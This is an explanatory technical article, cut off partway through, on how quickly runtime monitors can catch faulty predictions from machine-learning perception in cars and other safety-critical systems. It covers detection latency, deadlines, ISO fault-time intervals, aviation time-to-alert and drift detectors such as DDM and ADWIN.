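# How Quickly Deployed Safety-Critical Machine-Learning Systems Can Detect Faulty Individual Predictions

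## Why a running system cannot see its own errors

Automated cars, surgical robots and drones that pick their own landing sites depend on machine-learning perception, which is software that turns raw sensor data, mostly camera images, into a description of the surroundings. Engineers train a neural network on many examples, rather than writing rules by hand, until its outputs match the answers that people have supplied. They then install it in a machine, where it processes scenes that nobody has labelled. Some of its outputs will be wrong, and an output that is wrong in a way that matters for safety is called a faulty prediction. Runtime monitoring is the effort to catch faulty predictions while the machine is working, early enough for it to brake, stop or hand control to a person.

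A car is driving through a town at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second. Its camera feeds an object detector, a network that draws a box around each object it finds, assigns the object a class such as "pedestrian" or "car", and gives the box a confidence score between 0 and 1. The detector makes ten predictions a second, one per camera frame, so the car moves 1.39 metres between predictions. A pedestrian is standing in the road ahead, but the detector produces no box for her. The software that plans the car's path receives a list of objects without her in it and plans as if the road ahead were clear. The system reports no error because nothing in the software has malfunctioned. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* (Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan, 2023) uses much the same case, a driving detector at ten frames a second, to show why the delay before detecting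 an error matters. The car keeps moving during that delay, and if the delay is long enough, even full braking comes too late.

### The missing answer

A detector's accuracy is simple to measure before deployment. People mark the objects in thousands of test images, and engineers compare the detector's output with these marks, called the ground truth. If f(x) is the model's output on an input x and Ω(x) is the correct answer, accuracy is the share of test inputs for which f(x) = Ω(x).

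While driving, a car has the input x and the model's prediction f(x), but not the correct answer Ω(x). If it had a dependable source of correct answers, it would steer by that source and would not need the detector. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) defines a model's scope as the set of inputs on which the model is correct, and the perfect monitor as the function that returns 0 inside the scope and 1 outside it. Computing the perfect monitor requires Ω, so any monitor that engineers can build is an estimate of that function.

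Older safety equipment mostly avoids this problem. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, give the example of an industrial robot that must not hit anyone. A monitor compares the robot's braking distance with the distance to the nearest obstacle, which a laser measures directly. No sensor directly measures whether an object is a pedestrian. A laser can detect that something is there, but a car that stopped for everything the laser detected would stop too often to be useful.

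Good test results do not help much either, because an average over a test set does not show which frames on the road the system will get wrong. One image classifier in the experiments of Guérin and colleagues made errors even on its training data, misclassifying 127 of 50,000 images, an accuracy of 99.746 per cent. A detector with that error rate per frame, running at ten frames a second, would make a mistake about every 39 seconds.

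The confidence score is a poor substitute for the missing answer. Cheng and colleagues trained a network to read handwritten digits and then fed it 10,000 pictures of clothing. For about 4,000 of them, the network returned a digit with a probability between 0.95 and 1. This is partly due to the softmax function in the last layer, which converts the raw output x_i for each class into e^(x_i) divided by the sum of such terms over all classes. The results always add up to one, so even a shirt has to be classified as some mixture of digits. The driving example is worse, because the pedestrian has no box and therefore no score to inspect.

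Correct answers can arrive later. Companies commonly store frames from their vehicles, label them afterwards and retrain the model on them, as Ferreira and colleagues describe. This improves the next version of the detector, but it happens too late to help a pedestrian the current version has missed.

### Four kinds of error and four ways round

Cheng and colleagues list four ways in which a detector's output can be wrong: it can miss an object, report one that does not exist, assign the wrong class, or get the size wrong. Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020) give nearly the same list in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, but their last item also covers position and orientation.

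These errors differ in how easily a person in the car would notice them. A ghost object often makes the car brake or swerve for nothing, which a test driver can flag on the spot. *Failing to Learn* (2017) concentrates on missed objects partly for this reason, and partly because detectors of the time missed far more objects than they falsely reported. A missed object doesn't change the car's behaviour until that behaviour is already dangerous. The errors also differ in their consequences. Piazzoni and colleagues remark that if the car brakes for a "pedestrian" who turns out to be a cyclist, it is hard to say how much the mistake mattered.

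Without ground truth, none of the four can be found by direct comparison. Cheng and colleagues sort the indirect methods into four routes:

- Redundancy compares the prediction with one from another source. A lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, may return a cluster of points where the camera detector has reported nothing.
- Domain knowledge tests the output against physics and ordinary facts. A pedestrian does not move ten metres in a tenth of a second.
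- Consistency over time compares successive predictions. Someone who appears in one frame and again two frames later was almost certainly there in between.
- Monitoring the network's decision process looks at the activity of the neurons inside the network and compares it with the patterns that the training data produced.

Only the last method is specific to neural networks; engineers can apply the others to any perception software. None of them can directly establish whether a prediction is wrong, so they all rely on checks that can be made with what is on board the car, and these are imperfect substitutes. Two sensors may disagree without any indication of which one is at fault. If the detector misses a pedestrian in every frame, its record consistently shows an empty road.

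### One frame, two seconds, one winter

How long an error lasts decides both how dangerous it is and which methods have a chance of finding it.

Suppose first that the detector misses the pedestrian in one frame and finds her again in the next. This is an isolated error, meaning that it affects only one prediction. The car has moved 1.39 metres, but the miss has probably had no effect, because most driving software contains a tracker, a program that links detections from frame to frame and keeps a record of an object through short gaps. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) presents a case study of a car approaching a stopped vehicle. It assumes a tracker that drops an object after nine consecutive misses, and calculates that five more misses would lead to a crash. *Checklist to Define the Identification of TP, FP, and FN Object Detections*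 (2023) even allows testers to leave a single missed frame out of the error count if they can show that it is irrelevant to the driving task.

If the detector misses her for two seconds, it makes 20 wrong predictions in a row while the vehicle travels 27.8 metres, and a tracker like the one just described would drop her within the first second. An error that continues over consecutive predictions is called a persistent error. Misses in consecutive frames are not independent, because whatever hides an object in one frame will usually still be there in the next. If they were independent, with a one-in-ten chance of a miss per frame, 20 misses in a row would have a probability of 10^-20. *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) attributes one persistent failure of a lidar-based detector to the other car's distance and to black surfaces that absorb laser light.

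Piazzoni and colleagues ran an open-source driving program in a simulator to test how much the length of gaps in detection matters. They replaced the program's perception with a model that switched at random between detecting and missing the vehicle ahead, and varied both the share of time spent detecting and the average length of the gaps. Increasing the share of time spent detecting reduced collisions only until it reached about 75 per cent. The length of the gaps had a much stronger effect, and a car with poor detection overall could still avoid a collision if each gap was short.

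Even brief errors can be dangerous. In another of their scenarios, with a pedestrian crossing the road, the simulated car detected her in every frame, but its tracker lost her identity at random moments and treated her as a new object. As the chance of such a loss approached one half, the program could no longer estimate her speed, failed to predict that she would step into the car's path, and did not brake. These simulations tested one driving program with hand-made errors, so the 75 per cent figure can't be assumed to hold for other cars, though the effect of an error probably depends on the situation in those cars too.

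The last case takes months. Over a winter, the images slowly get worse as grime and scratches build up on the camera's lens cover and the light stays low. This is drift, a lasting change in the distribution of a model's inputs or in the relation between its inputs and the correct outputs. The second kind of change would occur if a road authority gave an existing sign a new meaning, so that the same image had a different correct output. Ferreira and colleagues count sensor faults, weather, and changes in the objects themselves among the causes of shifted inputs, as when a pedestrian detector trained in summer has to deal with winter coats.

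Drift changes how often predictions are wrong without making every one wrong, and no single frame marks where the trouble began. Guérin and colleagues illustrate this gradual decline with a classifier for small photographs. Its accuracy fell from 93.7 per cent on the original images to 80.4, 55.2 and 37.9 per cent at two, three and four times the original brightness. On the road, each extra error would still appear as an individual missed frame or missed pedestrian.

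### Wrong without drift, right despite it

Detecting unfamiliar inputs is a different problem from detecting wrong outputs, though much research has treated them as one. An out-of-distribution input is one unlike the data on which engineers trained the model, and a large literature covers how to detect such inputs. At twice the normal brightness, the classifier above was still right four times out of five, so a monitor that rejected all those images would mostly have discarded correct predictions. The classifier also made 127 mistakes on its own training images, none of which were unfamiliar inputs.

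Guérin and colleagues measured the gap between detecting unfamiliar inputs and detecting errors by simulating a flawless detector of unfamiliar inputs. They could do this because they had built the test sets themselves and knew which images were out-of-distribution. The simulated detector rejected all of those images and accepted every ordinary one. They ran it on 27 datasets with two networks each and counted how many of the networks' errors it caught. It did best when the unfamiliar images showed classes that the network had never been trained to name, but even then it missed more than 7 per cent of the errors in over half of the experiments. It did worse with altered or deliberately attacked images.

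Even that result overstates the share of errors an ideal detector of unfamiliar inputs would catch on the road. When an image belongs to none of the network's classes, every possible answer is wrong, so the detector catches an error each time it flags such an image. On an ordinary drive, nearly every frame resembles the training data, and errors on familiar inputs, which the detector misses, would make up a larger share of the total.

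Real detectors fall short of the ideal one as well. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, found that methods based on a model's uncertainty confuse difficult inputs with unfamiliar ones, that methods based on its internal features confuse distance with unfamiliarity, and that larger models and more data fix neither problem. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) judges monitors by what matters for safety, which is whether they reject wrong predictions and accept right ones, whatever the input looks like.

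### Monitors and their two mistakes

A monitor is a component that runs beside the model and checks whether the model's inputs, internal states or outputs can be trusted. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) describes a monitor as periodically evaluating the running system and raising an alert when its behaviour is undesirable. The alert goes to the rest of the system, a driver or an operator, and a fallback such as braking follows.

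*Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception* (Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner, 2025) groups monitors by whether they examine the input images, the activity of the network's inner layers, or its outputs. Ferreira and colleagues add signals from other sensors. Schotschneider and colleagues conclude that no single monitor covers every risk, because input checks catch gross anomalies but are worse at detecting subtle ones, inner-layer checks can take a lot of computing power, and output checks are affected by the overconfidence described above.

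Access to a network's inner layers may also help less than one would expect. Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, trained monitors to recognise bad frames, in which a lane-mapping network had drawn the lanes with an average error above half a metre. They scored each monitor by AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen bad frame a higher risk score than a randomly chosen good one (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The best monitor with access to the inner layers reached 0.780. One that used only the network's output reached 0.825, and adding the inner layers to it brought no statistically clear gain.

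Any monitor can make two kinds of error. A missed detection is a faulty prediction that raises no alert, and a false alarm is an alert when nothing is wrong. These are easy to confuse with the object detector's own errors, since it can also miss objects and report ones that are not there. Salvi and colleagues distinguish them by writing the detector's errors in capitals (FN, FP) and the monitor's in lower case (fn, fp). In the driving example, the detector makes a faulty prediction when it fails to report the pedestrian, and this becomes a missed detection only if the monitor raises no alert.

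Most monitors score each prediction and raise an alert when the score crosses a threshold. Cheng and colleagues show a simple version with their digit reader. They first soften its exaggerated probabilities, and the monitor then flags any image whose highest class probability is below 0.6. This filters out many images of clothing without affecting how real digits are handled. Raising the threshold to 0.9 would catch more shirts but also reject more untidy sevens that the system read correctly, and lowering it would do the reverse. If the scores of right and wrong predictions overlap, no threshold eliminates both missed errors and false alarms.

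The lane-mapping monitor shows how many frames a system may have to reject to reduce the share of bad ones it accepts. When Advani and colleagues had the output-only version reject the riskiest 20 per cent of frames, 32.9 per cent of the remaining frames were still bad by their definition. Rejecting 40 per cent lowered that to 23.5 per cent, but a car cannot brake for two frames out of every five. At ten predictions a second, even one false alarm per thousand correct predictions comes to about 36 an hour.

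Salvi and colleagues measured both undetected hazardous misses and false alarms for the stopped-vehicle case. A monitor built from a neural network left hazardous misses undetected in only 0.09 per cent of the images, but it raised false alarms on 77 per cent of them, well above the 43 per cent of a monitor that guessed at random. Their own monitor, which uses readable rules about weather, scene and image quality, raised false alarms on about 3 per cent. They count this as a success because the car stays usable. However, the monitor caught none of the hazardous misses, so its measured safety gain was zero. Hazardous misses made up around half a per cent of the roughly 2,300 test images, so the safety figures are based on about a dozen images.

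## Detection latency, deadlines and exposure

Counts of missed errors and false alarms leave out time. Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h and is 40 metres from a pedestrian when its detector starts missing her. If the monitor flags the error after three seconds, a test that scores images may record a success, but the car has already hit her. Detection latency is the time from the first faulty prediction to the alert. The deadline is the latest moment at which an alert still leaves enough time to avoid harm. Exposure is how long, how far or for how many predictions the system acts on faulty outputs before the alert.

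### From the first miss to a stopped car

Suppose the car also has a lidar, and a monitor compares the lidar's clusters of points with the camera detector's boxes. The monitor raises an alert after five consecutive frames in which a cluster in the car's path has no matching box. The pedestrian is 40 metres away when the detector first misses her. The table covers the period from that frame until the car stops. All its times are illustrative assumptions, as are the half-second for the brakes to respond and the braking rate of 7 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road.

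| Stage | What happens | Time (s) | Distance (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fault becomes observable | The lidar already returns a cluster from the pedestrian | 0 | 0 |
| The monitor gathers data | Four more frames follow the first miss | 0.40 | 5.6 |
| The monitor computes | It compares clusters and boxes for the fifth frame | 0.03 | 0.4 |
| The monitor decides | The fifth mismatch reaches the threshold | about 0 | about 0 |
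| The monitor alerts | A message reaches the brake controller | 0.02 | 0.3 |
| The fallback acts | The brakes respond (0.5 s) and stop the car (1.98 s) | 2.48 | 20.7 |

The detection latency is the sum of the first five rows, 0.45 seconds. The car stops after 27 metres, 13 metres short of the pedestrian.

The first row is zero only because the lidar gets enough points from her. If she were too far away to return more than a few, the mismatch would become observable later, and better monitor software couldn't shorten that delay. Some checks have a similar delay built in. A monitor that finds a missed object by comparing detections before and after a gap can't flag the gap until the object is detected again, so a two-second gap takes at least two seconds to find.

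Gathering data is the longest stage before the alert here, and its length is set by the engineers' choice of a five-frame threshold. A monitor that reacted to a single mismatch would raise the alert 0.4 seconds sooner, but it would also trigger braking for every stray lidar reflection.

Many papers use "latency" to mean only the time a computer takes to process one input. In the example, that time is 0.03 seconds, one fifteenth of the detection latency, so a processor twice as fast would bring the alert forward by only 0.015 seconds. A survey by Ferreira and colleagues of how researchers evaluate monitors lists about a dozen measures for detection. Nearly all of them score each input separately, and the only time measured is execution time. A paper can therefore report a latency of a few milliseconds for a monitor that needs seconds of data to find an error.

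Computing time matters once it exceeds the interval between frames. If the monitor needed 0.25 seconds per comparison and could handle only one at a time, it would skip two frames out of three. Five checks would then span 1.2 seconds, the alert would come after 1.47 seconds, and the car would need 41 metres to stop. Computing time varies widely between methods. Cheng and colleagues describe a monitor that stores the on-off patterns of neurons from the training data in a compact diagram, so the time to look up a new pattern grows only in proportion to the number of neurons. Other methods run a network several times on every image and measure how much the answers vary, which Ferreira and colleagues warn may take too long for many autonomous systems.

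### How much time the pedestrian leaves

A car can spend only as long on detection as its speed, its brakes and the distance allow. At speed v, with constant braking at rate a, it needs v²/(2a) to stop, which for 50 km/h and 7 m/s² is 13.8 metres. The half-second in which the brakes respond costs another 6.9 metres. Of the 40 metres to the pedestrian, 19.3 remain, and the car covers them in about 1.4 seconds, or 13 frame intervals. In general, with distance d and response time r, the time available for detection is

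D = d/v − v/(2a) − r.

Speed appears twice in this formula. A faster car reaches the pedestrian sooner and also takes longer to stop, so the available time shrinks quickly:

| Speed | 20 m | 40 m | 60 m | 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 1.3 s | 3.7 s | 6.1 s | 10.9 s |
| 50 km/h | none | 1.4 s | 2.8 s | 5.7 s |
| 70 km/h | none | 0.2 s | 1.2 s | 3.3 s |
| 100 km/h | none | none | none | 1.1 s |

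At 70 km/h and 40 metres, the alert can come no more than one frame interval after the first miss. Where the table shows "none", even an instant alert comes too late. If a wet road limits braking to 4 m/s², the time available for detection at 50 km/h and 40 metres falls from 1.4 seconds to 0.6. If the fallback is a driver who needs two seconds to look up and brake, the alert at that speed and distance would have to come about a tenth of a second before the first miss, even on a dry road.

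An alert just past the deadline may still reduce the harm, but impact speed rises fastest at the start of the delay. The car hits the pedestrian at a speed of √(2avs), where a is its braking deceleration, v is its speed before braking and s is how many seconds late the alert is. An alert 0.1 seconds late leads to an impact at 16 km/h, and one 0.3 seconds late leads to an impact at 27 km/h. A monitor that is usually slightly late therefore offers much weaker protection than one that is just in time.

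The same faulty prediction can also have no deadline, for example when the pedestrian is standing safely on the pavement and the car does not need to stop for her. Ferreira and colleagues cite work by Dreossi and colleagues, who found that a learned obstacle detector's errors were a threat only at certain combinations of speed and distance. Engineers therefore cannot set one required latency for a monitor in all conditions unless they use the shortest deadline the car could face and accept the false alarms that such a fast monitor produces.

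### Time limits for parts that break

Car makers already set limits of this kind for faulty electronics. The main safety standard for the electronics in road vehicles, ISO 26262, has a quantity called the fault tolerant time interval. *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (2024) gives the standard's definition of it as the minimum time from a fault in an electrical or electronic system to a possible hazardous event. The vehicle's safety mechanisms must detect the fault and react to it within that time. The time they take is the fault handling time interval, which includes a fault detection time interval and a fault reaction time interval, as *Automating Fault Detection Time Interval in Automotive Functional Safety Using HIL Simulation* (2025) explains. In short:

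detection interval + reaction interval = handling interval ≤ fault tolerant interval.

Detection intervals are also defined outside the car industry. Electropedia, the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary, defines *fault detection time* as the time between a failure and the detection of the resulting fault. The older name "undetected fault time", which describes the danger better, is now deprecated.

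If the first missed frame counts as the fault, the detection interval is the same as detection latency. The end of the fault tolerant time interval is harder to determine than the start. *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* reports that engineers in industry can record definitively when a fault occurs, but rely on subjective judgement to decide when the hazardous event begins. *A Fault Tolerant Time Interval Process for Functional Safety Development* (2019) defines the end as the violation of a safety goal, which is a top-level safety requirement for the vehicle. It also notes that ISO 26262 requires engineers to divide the interval but gives very little guidance on how.

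The choice makes a large difference in the driving example. Without braking, the car reaches the pedestrian 2.88 seconds after the first miss. Full braking can still prevent the collision if it starts within 1.89 seconds of that miss. The brakes take half a second to respond, which leaves 1.4 seconds for detection. An engineer who treats the impact as the hazardous event, and subtracts only the brakes' response time, would allow 2.38 seconds, and the brakes would take hold at the moment of impact. Subtracting the 1.98 seconds of braking as well would leave only 0.4 seconds, which is stricter than necessary because a braking car takes longer to cover the same distance.

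These intervals are also difficult to apply to machine learning because ISO 26262 covers only hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems, according to its vocabulary part, *Road vehicles* (2018). A detector that misses a pedestrian is usually not malfunctioning in the way that a camera with a broken cable is. ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise because the intended function is inadequate for a situation, even when every component works. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) covers artificial intelligence in road vehicles and includes a trained model's wrong outputs among the causes of danger.

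These two documents widen the range of causes that manufacturers have to consider, and engineers can apply the same time intervals to a model by treating the first faulty prediction as the fault. A tester who cuts a cable knows when the fault began, but a tester working with a model has to find the first faulty prediction in a simulation or a labelled recording. As a result, nobody can measure the detection interval directly in a car in normal use.

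Deciding which errors need a time limit also takes extra work. For electronics, engineers derive the handling interval from a failure mode and effects analysis, which examines how each part can fail and what would follow. Ferreira and colleagues point to a version for classifiers, developed by Salay and colleagues, for identifying misclassifications that could lead a vehicle to a dangerous action.

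### When detection has a guaranteed limit

For some failures, engineers can guarantee a maximum detection time. *Maxwait* (Paladino, Li and Lee, 2026) describes a mechanism for programs on separate computers that exchange time-stamped messages. Before a program moves on to time t, it waits until it has messages from all its inputs up to t, or until its own clock reads t plus a fixed allowance. If a message stamped t or earlier arrives after the program has moved on, the program runs a fault handler. Engineers choose the allowance, which limits how long a communication fault can go unnoticed.

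The guarantee covers only when a message arrives, so a false message can still satisfy it. One example from Paladino and colleagues is a remotely operated aircraft door. A computer-vision system reports whether a boarding ramp is in place, and the door's software disarms the evacuation slide only if it is. They argue that the door should wait indefinitely for this report, since opening an armed door would inflate the slide. But if the vision system mistakes something else for a ramp and reports it on time, no timeout will reveal the mistake. Similarly, a timeout will not catch an object list that arrives every tenth of a second but omits a pedestrian.

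Damera and Baras (2026), in *A SysML v2 Domain Library for ROS 2 Robot Architectures*, prove a bound for a broader class of faults. ROS 2 is a framework for robot software in which separate programs, called nodes, exchange messages. Their monitor repeatedly compares the nodes and connections that are running with an engineer's model of what ought to be running. The bound uses three times:

- δ is how long the system must stay unchanged before the monitor can read its state exactly.
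- h is the longest gap between two samples.
- η is the longest time from a sample to the report.

A departure from the model that persists long enough then produces a report within δ + h + η of its start. If the departure starts at time a, the first sample at or after a + δ comes no later than a + δ + h. By then the system has been unchanged for at least δ, so the monitor's reading is exact and contains the departure. The report follows within η.

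If the lidar monitor satisfied the same assumptions, with δ = 0.4, h = 0.1 and η = 0.05 seconds, it would raise an alert within 0.55 seconds of a departure, during which the vehicle would travel 7.6 metres. This is 0.1 seconds longer than the latency in the first table because a departure can begin just after a sample and go unobserved until the next one, whereas detection latency is measured from the faulty prediction.

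The proof assumes that the monitor is already sampling when the departure begins and that the departure lasts until the decisive sample. Intermittent errors can violate the second assumption. If the detector repeatedly misses the pedestrian in four frames and finds her in the fifth, the lidar monitor never raises an alert, because it alerts only after five misses in a row, even though 80 per cent of the predictions are wrong.

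Complete observation is an even stronger requirement. Damera and Baras describe a monitor that can return pass, fail or unknown. If it never gets enough information to rule out that a seemingly missing connection exists, the verdict can stay unknown forever, so the delay has no finite limit. A monitor that checks for missed pedestrians usually has this problem, because it has no complete list of the people in front of the car. The lidar monitor comes closer to complete observation than most, but the 0.55-second figure doesn't apply if the lidar also misses the pedestrian.

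Damera and Baras tested their monitor on the software of a ground robot. They changed the lidar program in three ways, giving it the wrong channel, the wrong message type and the wrong delivery settings, and the monitor reported each change from its first cycle. The tests confirm that the monitor finds such changes, but they do not measure the detection delay, because each change was present when the software launched. The monitor samples only every five seconds, and a car at 50 km/h travels 69 metres in that time.

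Their baseline run shows that a system can have the correct structure without making correct predictions. They ran the robot's software without a simulator, and every publishing node, including the obstacle detector, sent messages filled with default values. The monitor checks whether nodes and connections are in place, and it correctly found all 11 of each, even though the obstacle detector was not detecting anything.

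### What latency leaves out of exposure

A monitor with a latency of one second limits exposure to one second only if it flags the fault. If it never does, the latency is infinite, and exposure lasts until the error ends by itself or the car hits something. Published latencies usually cover only detected faults.

The clock must also start at the first faulty prediction. A test that starts timing when the monitor can observe the fault, or when a statistic begins to rise, omits time during which the car was already acting on wrong outputs. Exposure can also begin later than latency does. If a tracker keeps the pedestrian's track through the first few missed frames, the planner can still use it.

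The danger continues after the alert, although exposure by definition ends there. Ferreira and colleagues note that most studies of monitors do not investigate what the system should do after an alert. Handing control to a driver can be hazardous when the situation needs a fast reaction, and emergency braking may be unsafe on a motorway. A car that can't stop safely has to keep driving for a while in a reduced mode, and that period needs its own time limit. The guidelines part of ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018) covers such a limit, the emergency operation tolerant time interval, alongside the fault tolerant time interval.

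Even a guaranteed latency of one second protects the pedestrian only if the deadline is longer. It is longer at 50 km/h and 40 metres, and much shorter at 70 km/h. What matters is therefore how often the latency T is at most the deadline D, with both varying from fault to fault. If dangerous faults occur at a rate λ, the rate of unprotected faults is

λ(1 − P(T ≤ D)).

T is infinite for a fault that the monitor never flags. λ should include only faults that would cause harm without an alert, so it excludes the many isolated errors that disappear in the next frame.

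Suppose a hypothetical system has a λ of 0.1 per hour, or one dangerous fault every ten hours. Its monitor flags 90 per cent of these faults, and 95 per cent of those alerts come in time. P(T ≤ D) is then 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855, and the rate of unprotected faults is 0.0145 per hour, or one every 69 hours. Faults that the monitor never flags contribute 0.01 per hour to this rate, and late alerts contribute 0.0045. Making every alert instant would reduce the total to 0.01 per hour. Raising the share of flagged faults from 90 to 95 per cent, with no gain in speed, would reduce it slightly further, to 0.00975 per hour.

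The formula depends on the joint distribution of T and D, because the same conditions can affect both. Suppose half the faults occur on dry roads, where the deadline is 1.4 seconds and the monitor takes 0.4 seconds, and half occur in rain, where the deadline is 0.6 seconds and the monitor takes 0.9 seconds. The average latency of 0.65 seconds is well below the average deadline of 1.0 seconds, but every alert in the rain comes too late.

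### Why an average latency misleads

Even with a fixed deadline, average latency doesn't show how often a monitor is late. One monitor always takes 1.0 second to detect a fault. Another takes 0.2 seconds for 90 per cent of faults and 6 seconds for the rest, an average of 0.78 seconds. If the deadline is 1.4 seconds, the first monitor always meets it, while the second is late for one fault in ten despite its lower average.

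If the second monitor failed to flag its slow cases, its average latency over detected faults would improve to 0.2 seconds, but the car would be no safer because those alerts came too late. An average latency is therefore hard to interpret without the share of faults that never produced an alert. The share caught before the deadline is more useful, and some statistical criteria for detecting changes maximise that probability. It also helps to know which events mark the start and end of the measured time, as with the intervals that NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, asked Tesla to report.

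Detection times are likely to have long tails, because a monitor's chances of noticing an error, like the detector's misses, are not independent from one frame to the next. Suppose a monitor has a 50 per cent chance per frame of flagging 90 per cent of faults, but only a 2 per cent chance per frame of flagging the other 10 per cent, perhaps because those pedestrians are barely visible to any sensor. On average, it flags 45 per cent of faulty frames. If every fault had that same chance in each frame, independently, only about 0.04 per cent would go unflagged for 13 frames. In this example 7.7 per cent do, almost all of them from the difficult group. Measuring that share requires a test on complete sequences, because a test on shuffled single images gives only the average per frame.

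### Time-to-alert in satellite navigation

Aviation has long combined a time limit for alerts with a limit on how often that time limit may be missed. In Annex 10 to the Chicago Convention, the International Civil Aviation Organization sets a time-to-alert for satellite navigation, which is the maximum time allowed between the navigation system going out of tolerance and the equipment giving an alert. The limit is five minutes en route, where aircraft are far apart, and six seconds for a Category I precision approach, in which the pilot may descend to about 60 metres above the runway before having to see it.

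Each limit comes with an integrity requirement. The probability of an out-of-tolerance position without a timely alert must not exceed 2 × 10^-7 per approach for the precision approach, or 10^-7 per hour en route. The standard thus sets D for each phase of flight and limits the rate of faults for which T > D. A late alert counts the same as a missing one, so a manufacturer can't meet the requirement by detecting only the easy faults quickly.

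Receivers can meet the en-route figure partly because dangerous satellite faults are rare. A common calculation assumes about 10^-4 faults per hour among the satellites in use and allows the receiver's consistency check to miss one in a thousand, which gives 10^-7 undetected faults per hour. The hypothetical car has a dangerous fault every ten hours, so meeting the same figure would allow it to miss or detect late only one fault in a million.

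Aviation also has a source of correct answers. Ground stations at precisely surveyed positions compare the position they calculate from the satellites with their actual position, and can broadcast a warning when the two disagree. Cars have no comparable reference for where pedestrians are, so a car maker can estimate P(T ≤ D) only from simulations, staged tests and labelled recordings. The number of faults needed rises quickly as the claimed miss rate falls. If a monitor catches all of n independent faults in time, the true share that it misses or catches late could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95 per cent confidence. Showing that this share is below 5 per cent takes about 60 faults, or 600 hours of driving at one fault every ten hours, while showing that it is below one in a million takes three million faults, or 30 million hours.

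## Drift detection and the number of predictions it needs

A drift detector looks for a lasting change across many predictions, so its latency is mostly the time those predictions take to arrive. Some detectors track how often the model is wrong, which requires the correct answers. Others need no correct answers because they compare recent inputs or outputs with a stored reference sample, but they can only show that the inputs or outputs have changed, not that the model is making mistakes.

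### Watching the error rate

Detectors that track the error rate form the largest category in *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020), a review of the field. One of the most cited is the Drift Detection Method (DDM), which Gama, Medas and colleagues (2004), in *Learning with Drift Detection*, designed for models that receive the correct answer after each decision. After i predictions with a share p_i of errors, DDM calculates the standard deviation of that share:

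s_i = √(p_i(1 − p_i)/i).

DDM stores the values of p_i and s_i from the point where their sum was lowest, as p_min and s_min. When p_i + s_i rises to p_min + 2s_min, DDM gives a warning, and at p_min + 3s_min it declares drift. The system then trains a new model on the examples that have arrived since the warning. If the error rate falls again before reaching the drift level, DDM treats the warning as a false alarm.

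Suppose a classifier has made 1,000 predictions, 5 per cent of them wrong, and p_i + s_i is at its lowest at the end of that run. If every later prediction is wrong, DDM gives a warning at the 7th error and declares drift at the 14th. After 10,000 predictions with the same error rate, it needs 46 consecutive errors to declare drift, because each new error raises the overall error rate by less. The number of errors needed grows roughly with the square root of the number of earlier predictions.

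Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, avoid this by letting the data set the length of the window, the group of recent predictions over which a detector computes its statistic. Their method, ADWIN, splits the window into an older and a newer part at many possible points. If the error rates of the two parts differ by more than a threshold, it discards the older part. For parts of n₀ and n₁ predictions in a window of n, the threshold is

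ε = √(ln(4n/α)/(2m)), where 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁,

and α controls the rate of false alarms. With α = 0.002, ADWIN needs 9 consecutive errors after the record of 1,000 predictions and 10 after the record of 10,000. Smaller changes take much longer. If the error rate rises from 5 to 15 per cent after 10,000 predictions, ADWIN needs about 920 more to detect the change, or a minute and a half at ten predictions a second.

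Gama and colleagues tested DDM on artificial data in which they reversed or changed the rule for the correct answer after every 1,000 examples. On one such dataset, a neural network ended with an error rate of 48.9 per cent without DDM and 1.9 per cent with it. A simpler model, the perceptron, gained little or nothing on most of the datasets. DDM also raised no alert on census records from a single point in time, which should contain no drift. These results show that DDM helps a model recover, but they are final error rates and don't show how many examples DDM needed to raise an alert.

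### Labels that arrive late

All the counts above assume that the correct answer, or label, arrives immediately after the prediction. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 publications, notes that labels are often unavailable while a system is running, so engineers watch for changes in its inputs and outputs instead. In a car, fourteen wrong predictions in a row take 1.4 seconds, but if people need a week to label the stored frames, DDM can't detect drift until a week later.

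In medicine, the disease itself can cause the delay. If a model clears a mammogram that shows a cancer, nobody orders a biopsy, and the error stays hidden until the woman develops symptoms or has her next scan. Under the American College of Radiology's audit rules, a negative mammogram counts as a miss if a tissue diagnosis of cancer follows within a year. A clinic that reads 200 mammograms a week would read another 10,400 before it could finish counting one week's errors.

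The delay also distorts the measured error rate. When a model wrongly reports a cancer, follow-up tests usually reveal the mistake within weeks. The labels available at any time therefore cover most of the false reports but few of the missed cancers. If the model starts to make fewer cancer reports, both correct and false, its measured error rate can fall at first even though it is missing more cancers.

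### Comparing a window with reference data

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test compares the distribution of a single number, such as a model's confidence score, in a window of predictions with its distribution in a reference sample. The test statistic D is the largest difference, over all values x, between the shares of scores at or below x in the two samples. With a large reference sample and a window of n independent scores, the test signals a change at the usual 5 per cent level when D exceeds about 1.36/√n, which is 0.136 for 100 scores.

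*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) describes a monitor that applies this test to a model that rates texts as safe or unsafe. The monitor stores the first 100 or 200 scores as its reference and never updates them. A fixed reference is especially important for detecting slow drift. If a monitor on a car whose camera slowly gets dirty kept updating its reference, scores from dirty images would enter the reference, and the difference between it and new scores would stay small even as the camera got dirtier.

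The population stability index (PSI), which is common in credit scoring, sorts the values into bins. If w_b is the share of the window in bin b and r_b is the share of the reference, then

PSI = Σ (w_b − r_b) ln(w_b/r_b).

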